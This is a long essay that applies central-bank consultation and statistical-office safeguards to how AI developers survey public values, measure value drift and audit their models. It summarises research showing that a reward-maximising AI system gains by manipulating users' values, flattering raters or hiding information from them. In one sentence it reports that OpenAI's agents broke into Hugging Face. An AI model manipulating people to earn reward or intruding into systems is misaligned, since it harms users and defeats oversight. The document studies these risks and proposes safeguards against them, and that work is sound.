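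The bank can also influence the answers by explaining its policy first. In information experiments, a single sentence about the Fed's target moved people's inflation forecasts by about a percentage point, so a speech by a vice chair could easily affect the discussion after it. The Fed mostly kept its introductions short. The agenda in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Fed Listens* (2019) gave the hosts 15 minutes and the discussion 90, though the bank's own head of communications moderated it. The wording of the questions may have had more influence than the introductions, since several hosts asked about the costs and benefits of a "tight labor market", a phrase that already contains the Fed's view of the economy. Asking people for their opinions before and after the explanation would show how much of what they said came from the bank.

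The last problem is that the institution being advised also writes the summary. The staff memo's "little or no understanding" became "little understanding" in the public report. The minutes record that guests found low inflation desirable, but add that the Fed "could better communicate its reasons". By the end of the process, the Fed was treating the guests' preference mainly as a communication problem. The videos are public, so anyone can check the summary, but few people will watch 14 events. An outside rapporteur could write the summary instead, and the guests could approve it before policymakers see it.

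The purposes of these events help explain these problems. *Financial Citizenship*, a book on the legitimacy of central banks, describes communication as the mainstream answer to the objection that unelected experts have too much power. Dunn and colleagues list gathering views as the goal of Fed Listens, but they also mention transparency, accountability and help in explaining the review. The Fed could achieve those other aims without changing its strategy.

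### Asking a representative sample

A representative survey can show how many people in the country hold a view, which even a perfectly summarised meeting can't. Economists have long used surveys to study how people weigh inflation against unemployment. Stanley Fischer and John Huizinga did so with opinion polls in 1982, and *Households' Preferences Over Inflation and Monetary Policy Tradeoffs* (Pfajfar and Winkler, 2024) returned to the subject after the recent surge in inflation.

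Rafael Di Tella, Robert MacCulloch and Andrew Oswald took an indirect approach in their 2001 paper, *Preferences over Inflation and Unemployment*. They used surveys, mostly from 1975 to 1991, in which about a quarter of a million people in 12 European countries said how satisfied they were with their lives. After allowing for personal characteristics such as age and income, they examined how satisfaction changed with inflation and unemployment in each country over time. A 1-percentage-point rise in unemployment lowered average satisfaction as much as a rise of about 1.7 points in inflation.

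By that measure, a policy that cuts inflation by 2 points but raises unemployment by 1.5 points would make people less satisfied overall, because the extra unemployment lowers satisfaction as much as about 2.6 points of inflation would (1.5 × 1.7). The figure is an average from a period when inflation was often high, so it may not apply when inflation rises from 1% to 3%. It also doesn't settle how to share the losses, since inflation affects nearly everyone a little and a recession does great harm to the minority who lose their jobs.

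The indirect method avoids asking people about a trade-off that many of them don't believe in. The American information experiments suggested that people tend to think low inflation and low unemployment go together. Someone who thinks this may give a number when asked how much unemployment she would accept to bring inflation down, even if the question makes no sense to her. But life satisfaction only shows how people felt under past conditions, not which policy they would choose if they understood the options.

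A deliberating panel comes closer to showing that. The organisers choose a cross-section of the public at random, give them time and balanced evidence, let them question experts who disagree, and then ask for their recommendations. None of the four central banks based its strategy review on such a panel. The St. Louis Fed asked its advisory councils to deliberate, but their members came from industries such as farming, health care and property. A panel's conclusions depend heavily on who picks the experts, and its members stop being typical of the public as they learn, as experienced survey panel members do. A bank can therefore use the panel's conclusions as evidence of what informed citizens would accept, but not of what the public currently thinks.

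Small random panels also miss small groups. With unemployment at 4%, a panel of 25 adults would probably include at most one unemployed person. Open meetings with invited guests are better for hearing from such people, and for learning about problems that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire. Powell made a similar point in May 2020, when some of the guests returned by video to describe the pandemic and he told them that they add "depth and definition" to the data (Federal Reserve, 2020). A bank could use such meetings to find out what to ask, a survey to learn how common each view is, and a deliberating panel for choices that require some understanding of the trade-offs.

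## Measuring how far an AI system moves the values it is aligned to

Many of the people a central bank consults have heard little of its message, but an AI developer may be consulting people who talk to its system every day. If the system has changed what they value, the developer will train the next version on values that the previous one helped to form. How serious this is depends mainly on how strongly the system influences people and how directly their answers feed back into training.

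### Where alignment targets come from

Most developers rely heavily on raters, who compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices, and then trains the AI system to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the blunt answer scores higher and the system learns to give it to everyone.

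In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) point out that a comparison doesn't record why a rater preferred an answer, how strongly, or whether she was thinking of herself or of society. They also analysed what 1,500 people across 75 countries wrote when a survey asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the responses, and no other value reached a quarter. People meant different things by truthfulness, with some wanting claims with sources, some expert opinion and some unpopular views.

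Developers also train on written principles. Anthropic published a long constitution for its chatbot Claude in January 2026, and *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says this constitution directly shapes Claude's behaviour. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, so earlier versions of the system contributed to the principles for later ones.

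More than a dozen outsiders reviewed Anthropic's constitution, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026). One of them, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that Anthropic doesn't claim that the document flows "from the governed". Amanda Askell, the constitution's lead author, told W Magazine in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that she hopes to hear from the major religious and political groups in the United States and then from other countries.

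In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a roughly representative sample of about 1,000 American adults to vote on rules for a chatbot or add their own (*Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) compares a model trained on the public's rules with one trained on Anthropic's standard rules. Little of this experiment reached Anthropic's products, though the Claude 3 models of March 2024 took one principle from it, on respect for disability rights.

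OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. Its post *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with around 1,000 people, and *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reports a fuller exercise. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 requests and ranked four possible answers to each. An AI model ranked the same answers by applying the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

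OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. Its reviewers weighed risks that the participants hadn't been asked to consider, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI didn't ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

AI models were also involved in almost every step of this exercise. They wrote the answers that people ranked, judged what the Model Spec implied and drafted some of the changes. OpenAI acknowledges that the model that did the ranking had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec.

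Staff currently make the final decisions at both companies. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Model Spec, and people from several departments approve the final version, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Public feedback is one input among several. As with Fed Listens, outsiders cannot easily tell how much the public's answers affected the decisions. The public's preferences enter training more directly through ratings. The staff who write the principles presumably use these systems too, so the systems may also influence them.

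### Rewards that an AI system can influence

Performative target shift, named after performative prediction, occurs when an AI system changes its own alignment target by influencing people. Großmann (November 2026) separates this problem from deciding whose values should count and from finding out what people want. A developer could solve both and still see the target move once people start using the system.

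Carroll, Foote and colleagues had already worked out a formal version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). The usual model of a task has states of the world, actions, probabilities for what each action leads to, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′), which scores the step from state s, through action a, to the next state s′. Carroll and colleagues replace this single function with a family of reward functions, R(θ), where θ now stands for a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ as well as the outside world, so the same person may score the same event differently later on.

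In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob gives the first exposure a score of −100, but it makes him a believer, and he then gives each later one +100. Over three steps, showing him the theories earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. If leaving him alone scores zero, a system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step will convert him.

The developer could instead judge everything by Bob's initial values, and the system would then leave him alone. But if Bob is already a believer when the developer first asks him, the system will keep him a believer and pull him back whenever he begins to doubt. Asking him again may not help, because a believer will say he wants to stay as he is.

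Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple case in which the system can change a person's values once and can't change them back. Each step is scored by the values the person holds at that time. If the system can earn a higher average score per step after changing those values than it can without changing them, the highest-scoring behaviour over a long enough period always includes the change. Making the system look only one step ahead doesn't reliably prevent this. For example, a headline that tricks someone into clicking earns a reward at once, while the loss of trust comes later.

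They compare eight ways to choose whose values should judge the system, and find a weakness in each. These are five of them:

| Values that judge the system | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's values at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Her values at the end | Her earlier objections don't count |
| Her values at the start | The system can lock them in, or serve an ambition that makes her unhappy |
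| The values she would have had without the system | The system can't help her improve on them |
| Every set of values she could come to hold | Often the only acceptable behaviour is to do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think training on ratings is closest to the second row, because raters judge an answer after it has affected them. An answer can therefore score well by flattering a rater or hiding information from her.

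These results are about what earns the highest score in small artificial examples. They don't show that any system in use has learned to change people's values. But a target can drift even when the system gains nothing from influencing anyone.

### How a target can drift

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer surveys the public on how acceptable it is for AI systems to act without asking permission, and the average answer is 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Training is imperfect, so the model always ends up 5 points above its target. In each cycle of surveying and training, public opinion moves a tenth of the way towards the model.

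If the developer surveys the public again every cycle, the target moves with opinion. The first target is 50, the model is at 55 and opinion moves to 50.5. The next target is 50.5, the model is at 55.5 and opinion moves to 51. Opinion drifts by 0.5 points a cycle until it reaches the end of the scale. The measured gap between the model and its target is always 5 points, so a developer who checked only that gap would see no change.

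If the developer freezes the target at the first survey, the model stays at 55 and the drift approaches 5 points. If the target gives half its weight to the first survey and half to the latest, the drift approaches 10 points. With opinion at 60, the target is 55 and the model is at 60, so the model no longer moves opinion. In general, the drift approaches 5 / w, where w is the weight on the first survey.

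A serious drawback of freezing is that the developer misses real moral change. Suppose that, without any AI, people would have moved up the scale by 0.5 points every cycle for good reasons of their own. The last column shows the total change in opinion in that case.

| Target | Drift after 10 cycles | Drift after 50 cycles | Change after 50 cycles if opinion also moves by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
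| Latest survey | 5.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| Half first survey, half latest | 4.0 | 9.2 | 18.5 |
| First survey only | 3.3 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| No AI system | 0 | 0 | 25.0 |

With the frozen model, opinion moves by only about 10 points, when it would have moved by 25 without the system. Using the latest survey doubles that 25-point change, and the developer can't tell from the survey which half the system caused. With the compromise, the change in opinion is still off by 6.5 points. The developer would do better with a target that followed what opinion would have been without the system. That would allow the change that would have happened anyway and limit the system's own effect to about 5 points, but the developer would have to estimate that opinion, because it can't be surveyed once the system is in use.

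High agreement between the model and the public is weak evidence of success. If the target is frozen and nothing else changes, the gap between the model and current opinion falls from 5 points to 1.7 after ten cycles because the public moves towards the model. A rise in a figure like OpenAI's 80% could therefore mean that the developer has learned from people or that people have learned from the system.

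The example assumes that the model always errs in the same direction. If each error were equally likely to be 5 points too high or too low, most of the drift under repeated surveys would cancel out, typically leaving about 3.5 points after 50 cycles instead of 25.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, use similar equations for personal assistants. Each assistant keeps a running estimate of its user's values, M, and the user's own values, V, move towards that estimate:

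new M = (1 − λ)M + λV, and the pull on V = α(M − V).

Here λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, and α is how strongly it influences the user. Because the estimate lags, the assistant pulls its user towards what she used to value. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind conclude that the main danger is an assistant that doesn't adapt when circumstances change. People in their model also use the assistant more when it matches their values, so a user and her assistant can go on trusting each other while both lose touch with the world.

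An assistant that updated almost at once would have hardly any influence in this model, because M would be nearly equal to V. The model leaves out the steady training error that causes the drift in the example above. When there is both an error and a lag, a developer who updates the target faster tracks real change more closely but lets the error build up more.

### Changed opinions and changed values

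How much any of this matters depends on the size of the pull, for which the example used an invented figure of a tenth. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment that comes closest to measuring it. Fifty-three young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each person then discussed four acts with a chatbot instructed to change their ratings, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral subjects.

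When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 immediately and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7, though those figures come from only 26 people. Ratings of the other acts barely changed. People found the two chatbots equally convincing, which Teng and colleagues take as a sign that they didn't notice the attempt to influence them. That is a weak test, because someone can notice that a chatbot is arguing with her without finding it unusually convincing.

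A bigger weakness of the design is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, arguing for leniency if a rating was above the midpoint and for strictness if it was below. Extreme answers tend to move towards the middle anyway when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues report that they ruled this out in a separate analysis. But the stable average for the control acts doesn't rule it out, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones could cancel out. Choosing the direction of the chatbot's argument at random would have been a cleaner test.

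The paper's title refers to values, but people rated the same acts each time, so the experiment shows only that their opinions of those acts changed. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) separates people's preferences into layers, from passing wants, through practical goals and long-term commitments, to abstract values such as security or benevolence. A participant could care about fairness as much as before and now think that a particular manager had a good excuse. If she had come to care less about fairness, she should also judge other acts differently, including ones she never discussed with the chatbot. The closest the experiment came to testing this was asking how severely to punish the person, and the chatbot's effect on those answers was small and inconsistent.

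Larger effects on opinions are well documented. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Francesco Salvi and others in which GPT-4, given basic demographic information about people, was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time. They also cite a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and others in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. People who lose a false belief may be applying the same values to better information, so this isn't evidence of changed values either.

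The chatbot in the Hong Kong experiment had instructions to persuade, whereas an ordinary assistant may be helping with a spreadsheet. The experiment shows what such a system can do in one conversation and probably overstates the effect of an average one. But many people talk to assistants every week for years, and nobody can work out the total effect from a single session.

If chatbots pushed strict people towards leniency and lenient people towards strictness, as in Hong Kong, a country's average opinion might stay the same while individual opinions converged. A developer therefore needs to measure the spread of opinion as well as the average.

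### How to measure the shift

Carroll and colleagues define influence as the difference between how a person's values develop with the system and how they would have developed if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe both for the same person, so a developer has to estimate the second from other people.

The developer should first run a baseline survey before releasing the system, and keep the questions unchanged afterwards. To help separate opinions from values, the survey should include concrete cases, trade-offs between values, and some cases people are unlikely to discuss with a chatbot. For most questions it is too late to get a baseline from before chatbots existed, though some long-running surveys of values go back that far. A developer can still take a new baseline before each major release and measure what that release adds.

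The next step is to compare people who use the system a lot with people who use it little. Suppose average opinion rises in a year from 50 to 56 among heavy users and from 50 to 53 among light users. If both groups would otherwise have changed equally, the system moved heavy users 3 points more than light users. But light users also hear the system's views from friends, colleagues and the news. If they get a fifth of the influence that heavy users get, the 3 points are four-fifths of the effect on heavy users, which is therefore 3.75 points. The groups may also differ in age, work and education, so their opinions could have moved apart without any AI.

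Each survey should include fresh respondents to limit panel conditioning, the change in people's answers that comes from having been surveyed before. Kanwal and Tran describe asking people about their preferences as an intervention in itself, since people often form a preference only when asked. Fresh respondents solve only the problem of repeated questions. AI systems may still have shaped their values, since new respondents have used these systems as much as anyone else.

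Randomised trials give the best evidence. A developer could give a random group of people access for several months, then compare their values with those of people who weren't given access. It could also give two random groups different versions of the system and compare their values at the end. The second design is easier to run now, because people without access in the first can use a competitor's chatbot instead. But comparing two versions misses any influence they share.

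Such a trial has to be very large to detect a small drift. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the trial needs about 39,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. A 5-point difference needs only about 400. In the earlier example, a developer running a trial of ordinary size would probably not detect the drift until several cycles after the first. A trial also doesn't measure the effect of everyone's friends using the system too.

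Finally, the developer has to check that people wrote the survey answers themselves. If a fifth of respondents let a chatbot answer for them, and its answers are 5 points above public opinion, the survey average rises by 1 point although nobody's opinion has changed. The developer would then be training the model partly on its own output. Interviewing a random subset by telephone or in person would help show how large the problem is, but people also answer differently to an interviewer, so a gap between the interview and survey answers isn't proof that a chatbot wrote some of them. Software meant to detect AI text misses some of it and flags some human writing.

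The same check should cover AI models that interpret the answers. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale had people and an AI model sort the same responses by the values they expressed. Two people agreed with each other only moderately, scoring 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. People and the AI scored 0.55 on the same sample. The AI did no worse than a second person, but people sort these responses too inconsistently for the comparison to reveal a small bias in the AI's sorting.

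Even a precise estimate wouldn't show whether the influence was acceptable. A 3-point shift could come from flattery or from a good argument that people were glad to hear. Carroll and colleagues found that the influence in Bob's conversion could seem desirable if they changed the story but kept the mathematics the same.

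## Which safeguards carry over to AI systems

A developer that has measured how its system influences people still has to decide how much influence to accept, and outsiders need a way to check that decision. Central banks and statistical offices have safeguards for this, but these depend on conditions that most AI developers lack.

### Where the comparison is weakest

Whether the Fed has done its job is fairly easy to judge, because a separate agency compiles the index that shows whether prices are stable. There is no such index for values, so even a developer that knew exactly how far its system had changed people's values would have no agreed measure of whether those values had got better or worse.

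Outsiders can check a process even when they can't check its outcome. Statistical offices already rely on this, because nobody can observe the true cost of living and compare it with the index, but people can check whether the office announced a change in advance and followed its own rules. A reviewer could likewise check whether an AI developer fixed its survey questions before seeing any answers, and whether it gave reasons for each result it ignored. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the related point that many safety risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model itself.

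Checking the process can expose a developer that adjusts its method to get the answer it wants, but is much less useful against honest mistakes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed its rules when it filled in the missing rents of October 2025, and its inflation figures were still too low. New rents from the same homes corrected that error within six months, but no later survey will show what people's values would have been without AI.

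AI systems also have far more contact with the public than central banks do. Most Americans don't know the Fed's inflation target, while a regular user may have hundreds of long conversations with an assistant. Anyone can read a speech by the Fed chair and object to it, but conversations with an assistant are private. If the assistant is biased, its users may not realise that millions of others have heard the same thing. The bias then works like the mistaken story in Morris, Shin and Tong's example, which had already affected everyone's private evidence.

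An AI developer can run randomised trials of its product, which a central bank can't do with interest rates. A developer's influence is probably larger than a central bank's and also easier to measure, provided someone independent can see the data.

Statistical offices have a public duty to serve everyone impartially, whereas most AI developers are companies, and a model that agrees with its users may keep more of them. But legislatures can impose duties on companies, as the United States did in 2002 on the auditors of listed companies. Public status also protects impartiality less than it appears to, as the dismissal of the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics showed. A government that measured its citizens' values and told developers which ones to follow could do more harm than a biased company. The statistician's freedom to choose methods and publish results is the part worth copying,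 and a law could give a private body the same freedom.

Values are harder to average than prices. Suppose half the public is at 20 on a 100-point scale and the other half at 80. A model trained to match the average of 50 takes a position that nobody holds. Price indices have a milder version of this problem, since few households buy the average basket. Statisticians respond by publishing the weights and producing separate indices for some groups. Similarly, an AI developer could publish the full spread of answers and let users choose how the model behaves on questions that divide the public. The developer would still need common rules for behaviour that affects other people, and someone would have to decide where those rules apply.

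Models also change much faster than price indices. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gap between a leading company's releases at about two months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gave over a year's notice before it changed how it measured housing costs, and a developer might release six models in that time. But principles don't have to change as often as models. The Fed sets interest rates eight times a year but reviews its strategy only about every five years. A developer could revise its principles once a year and test every new model on the same cases between revisions, since a new model may interpret unchanged principles differently.

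### Laws and pledges by late 2026

Many of the new rules rely on independent verification organisations, licensed outside bodies that test whether an AI system meets set criteria. Kalkar and colleagues compare the American laws and bills, and StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Newsom signed the two Californian bills. The table also includes the main voluntary commitments.

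| Measure | Does it bind developers? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Yes, large developers of the most advanced models need a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Catastrophic risks |
| California SB 813, September 2026 | No, the state will approve verifiers by 2028 but nobody has to use one | Safety and risk, mainly of models |
| California AB 1405, September 2026 | No, but AI auditors must register by 2029 | No particular risk |
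| White House accord, September 2026 | No, six companies signed voluntarily | Internal controls and outside audits |
| Anthropic's agreement with METR, October 2026 | No law requires it | Risks, incidents and company practices |
| OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, November 2026 | No law requires them | Safety, on terms that differ by assessor |

Of the measures discussed here, only the one in Illinois requires developers to be audited. A bill in Congress, also aimed at catastrophic risks, would require assessments every six months. A separate federal draft would override some state AI laws and might affect the Illinois measure before its first audits. Few other governments go this far. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only the EU legally required developers to evaluate their models, in a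 sample that excluded the United States and China.

Duball describes the accord as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The controls they named are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

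In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has so far done more to keep that promise. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, now have office space at Anthropic and access to the company's internal systems. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction.

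OpenAI's assessors have less freedom. In many cases OpenAI approves the members of their teams and chooses which staff they can interview, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Mowshowitz (2026), who praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also criticises the agreements, arguing that they fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive promised.

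Kalkar and colleagues list no law or bill aimed at an AI system's influence on public values. Connecticut's small pilot scheme could cover it, because the state sets the standards, but the three measures that call for regular audits or assessments of advanced models all focus on catastrophic risks. A draft bill Anthropic has proposed to Congress would have the government act only on an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a threshold that a slow change in values would never meet. The outside tests OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 covered autonomy, deception, laboratory work and hacking. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could neglect the harms that affect people most.

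The closest existing rule is probably in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers should assess. That category is aimed at the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour, so drift caused by ordinary, helpful conversations would be hard to fit under it.

### Adapting seven safeguards

| Safeguard | What made it work | Do AI developers have this? | What an adapted version needs |
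|---|---|---|---|
| Independent measurer | Professionals choose the methods and release dates | Rarely, since developers pick their evaluators | Appointment and funding outside the developer's control |
| Published methods | Outsiders can recalculate the figure | Partly, since some principles are public but training isn't | Decision rules published before the survey, with some test cases kept secret |
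| External review | Reviewers have access, and someone acts on their findings | Access is growing, but nobody has to respond | A deadline for a public reply |
| Separate producer and user | One body compiles the figure and another uses it | No | A survey body separate from the staff who write the principles |
| Limit on self-influenced signals | Mostly untested, but the bank needs other sources | They have other sources but no published limit | A stated cap on the weight of user feedback |
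| Old and new series together | The old method keeps running for a time | They could easily do it | Old questions and an old model kept for comparison |
| Public consultation | People raise problems that the data miss | Yes, in experiments | Written replies, and a check that participants recognise their views |

Independence depends in large part on funding. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and that METR investigated the attack using credits OpenAI had paid for. Before METR could publish its evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026), OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. Neither fact shows that METR softened its findings, but a statistical office would not be considered independent if the finance ministry had to approve its releases.

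Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who own shares in the company they evaluate. That helps, though Anthropic still chooses the evaluators. The researchers in New York's state-run testing programme don't work for the developers, but they can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

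Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory fund that developers would pay into, with an administrator who would choose and pay the verifier for each evaluation. A developer could object to a verifier with a conflict of interest but couldn't pick a friendlier one. This is meant to avoid the problem with credit ratings before 2008, when a bank that didn't get the top rating for its mortgage securities could take them to another agency.

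The proposal also borrows from American audit regulation, which requires listed companies to pay a fee to the board that oversees auditors. That fee funds only the board, and companies still hire and pay their own auditors. The AI fund would therefore be a bigger change than the comparison suggests, and developers are likely to resist it.

Outsiders can recalculate a price index if its method is published, but they can't reproduce a model from its constitution, so they need to test the finished model. A developer that knows the test cases can train for them. Statistical offices have a similar problem, so they publish their formulas but not the names of the shops they visit, and Argentina's government tried to find out those names. A reviewer of AI models could publish some test cases and keep others secret. In a simulation from *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026),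 private tests brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further from it on a few.

Reviewers also need enough staff and the right data. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The bigger obstacle to studying influence on values is that Anthropic does not let METR see customer data. There are good privacy reasons for this, so a study would need either volunteers who share their conversations or totals that the company calculates and a reviewer checks.

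Access achieves little if nobody acts on the findings, as Britain's statistics regulator discovered. Kalkar and colleagues suggest letting a verifier report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. A company then couldn't pass by withholding information. They also report a concern that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and ways of thinking. This matters more when evaluating values than when evaluating hacking, because a successful break-in is hard to dispute.

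A developer can easily start separating the producer from the user now by hiring an outside survey organisation. The separation becomes harder when an AI model sorts the answers. Tam (2026), in *Verify and Protect Before You Trust*, ranks ways for statistical offices to check work done by AI. A fresh session of the same model is the weakest check, a different company's model is better, and a human reviewer or real data with a known answer is best. Tam requires at least the middle level. That may not be enough for surveys about AI, because models trained on similar text can share a bias, so people should also sort a sample of the answers by hand.

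A cap on the weight given to self-influenced signals has the weakest evidence behind it, since the case for it comes mostly from Morris and Shin's model. But an AI developer could apply such a cap more transparently than a central bank could, because a reviewer with access to the training process could check how much weight user ratings received.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) shows how such a limit could adjust automatically. It adapts Basel III, the international rules that make banks hold more capital when they take more risk. One measure multiplies the computing power used to train a model by scores from 0 to 1 for the model's autonomy and reach. If the reach score rises from 0.2 to 0.8 and nothing else changes, the measure quadruples and the developer has to add safeguards, such as more testing.

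Mehta designed this for security and loss-of-control risks in systems that companies use internally, but a developer could apply the same idea to values. It could announce that user feedback will get less weight whenever a trial finds that its system has moved opinion by more than a set amount. It would have to explain any departure from this rule publicly, as bank regulators do when they override a standard indicator of risky lending. Part of the comparison fails because a bank's capital pays for its losses, whereas more testing can't give people back the opinions they would otherwise have had.

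Mehta also describes a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which governments license private regulators that compete for developers' business. The government sets the results the regulators must achieve. That could work for security, but for values it would mean the government decides what people should come to believe. A licence to review values should therefore set standards for the review process instead.

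Running the old and new versions side by side is the easiest safeguard to adapt. A developer can give two models the same thousand requests and publish both sets of answers. This shows how the model has changed but not how the public has, so the old survey questions also have to stay in use. When a new model comes out every two months, the developer could keep one from each year as a fixed reference.

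Consultation is already common, though it can't give a developer the authority that a central bank gets from a legislature. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verifiers, in which 56% of Americans trusted independent experts to develop guardrails for AI. That shows support for expert safety rules, but it doesn't show that people want experts or companies to choose an assistant's values.

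### Revising a principle after a new survey

In a hypothetical case, a developer has a principle that its assistant should not raise moral objections to a legal request unless the user asks for them. In an earlier survey, 40% of respondents wanted the assistant to object more readily. The developer thinks opinion has changed and wants to know whether to revise the principle.

A common fund chooses and pays a university survey centre to do the research. The developer and its critics can suggest questions, but the centre decides the wording. Before the interviews begin, the developer publishes its decision rule. Under this rule, the developer will change the assistant's default behaviour only if a majority of the public wants the change under both the old wording and a new, clearer one, after subtracting the estimated influence of its own system.

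The centre interviews 4,000 people it hasn't surveyed before. Half hear the old question and half hear the new one, and the share who want more objections is 48% with the old question and 52% with the new. The centre also runs a six-month trial with 10,000 users, half using the current assistant and half using a version that stays out of moral questions. At the end, support for more objections is 6 points higher among users of the current assistant, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

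About half of the public uses the assistant, so the centre estimates that the system raised overall support by 3 points. Subtracting this leaves 45% under the old wording and 49% under the new one, so the proposal fails. A developer that had asked only the new question would have seen support rise from 40% to 52% and concluded that a majority now favoured change. The correction is rough, because people who have used the assistant for years may have been influenced more than a six-month trial can show.

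A named committee at the developer makes the decision, since no law gives that job to anyone else. Its members have no part in the survey and no responsibility for sales. They can depart from the published rule if they give written reasons. In this case they keep the default and let users switch on moral objections.

The survey centre publishes the results and the anonymous answers on a date fixed in advance, and the developer sees them at the same time as everyone else. The developer then publishes a draft decision and takes comments for two months. It also asks some of the people surveyed whether the draft reflects what they meant. With the final decision, it publishes the old and new models' answers to the same 500 requests.

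A verification organisation that took no part in the survey reviews the whole process. It recalculates the percentages, confirms that the decision rule was set before the interviews, and tests the new model on cases the developer hasn't seen. It can publish its report without the developer's approval, and the developer has 60 days to reply in public. Dividing the work this way avoids a problem with the Boskin Commission, where some members were assessing their own research.

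A developer could do most of this without a new law, though it couldn't create a compulsory fund alone. The trial also covers only one company's assistant. If five popular assistants all encourage moral objections, people using the quiet version of one will hear the same view from the other four, and each company's trial will underestimate the influence. Mehta similarly argues from the 2008 banking crisis that reviewing each model's safety separately misses risks that build up across the industry. The common fund could therefore also pay for a regular survey that covers every major assistant and includes people who rarely use any of them.
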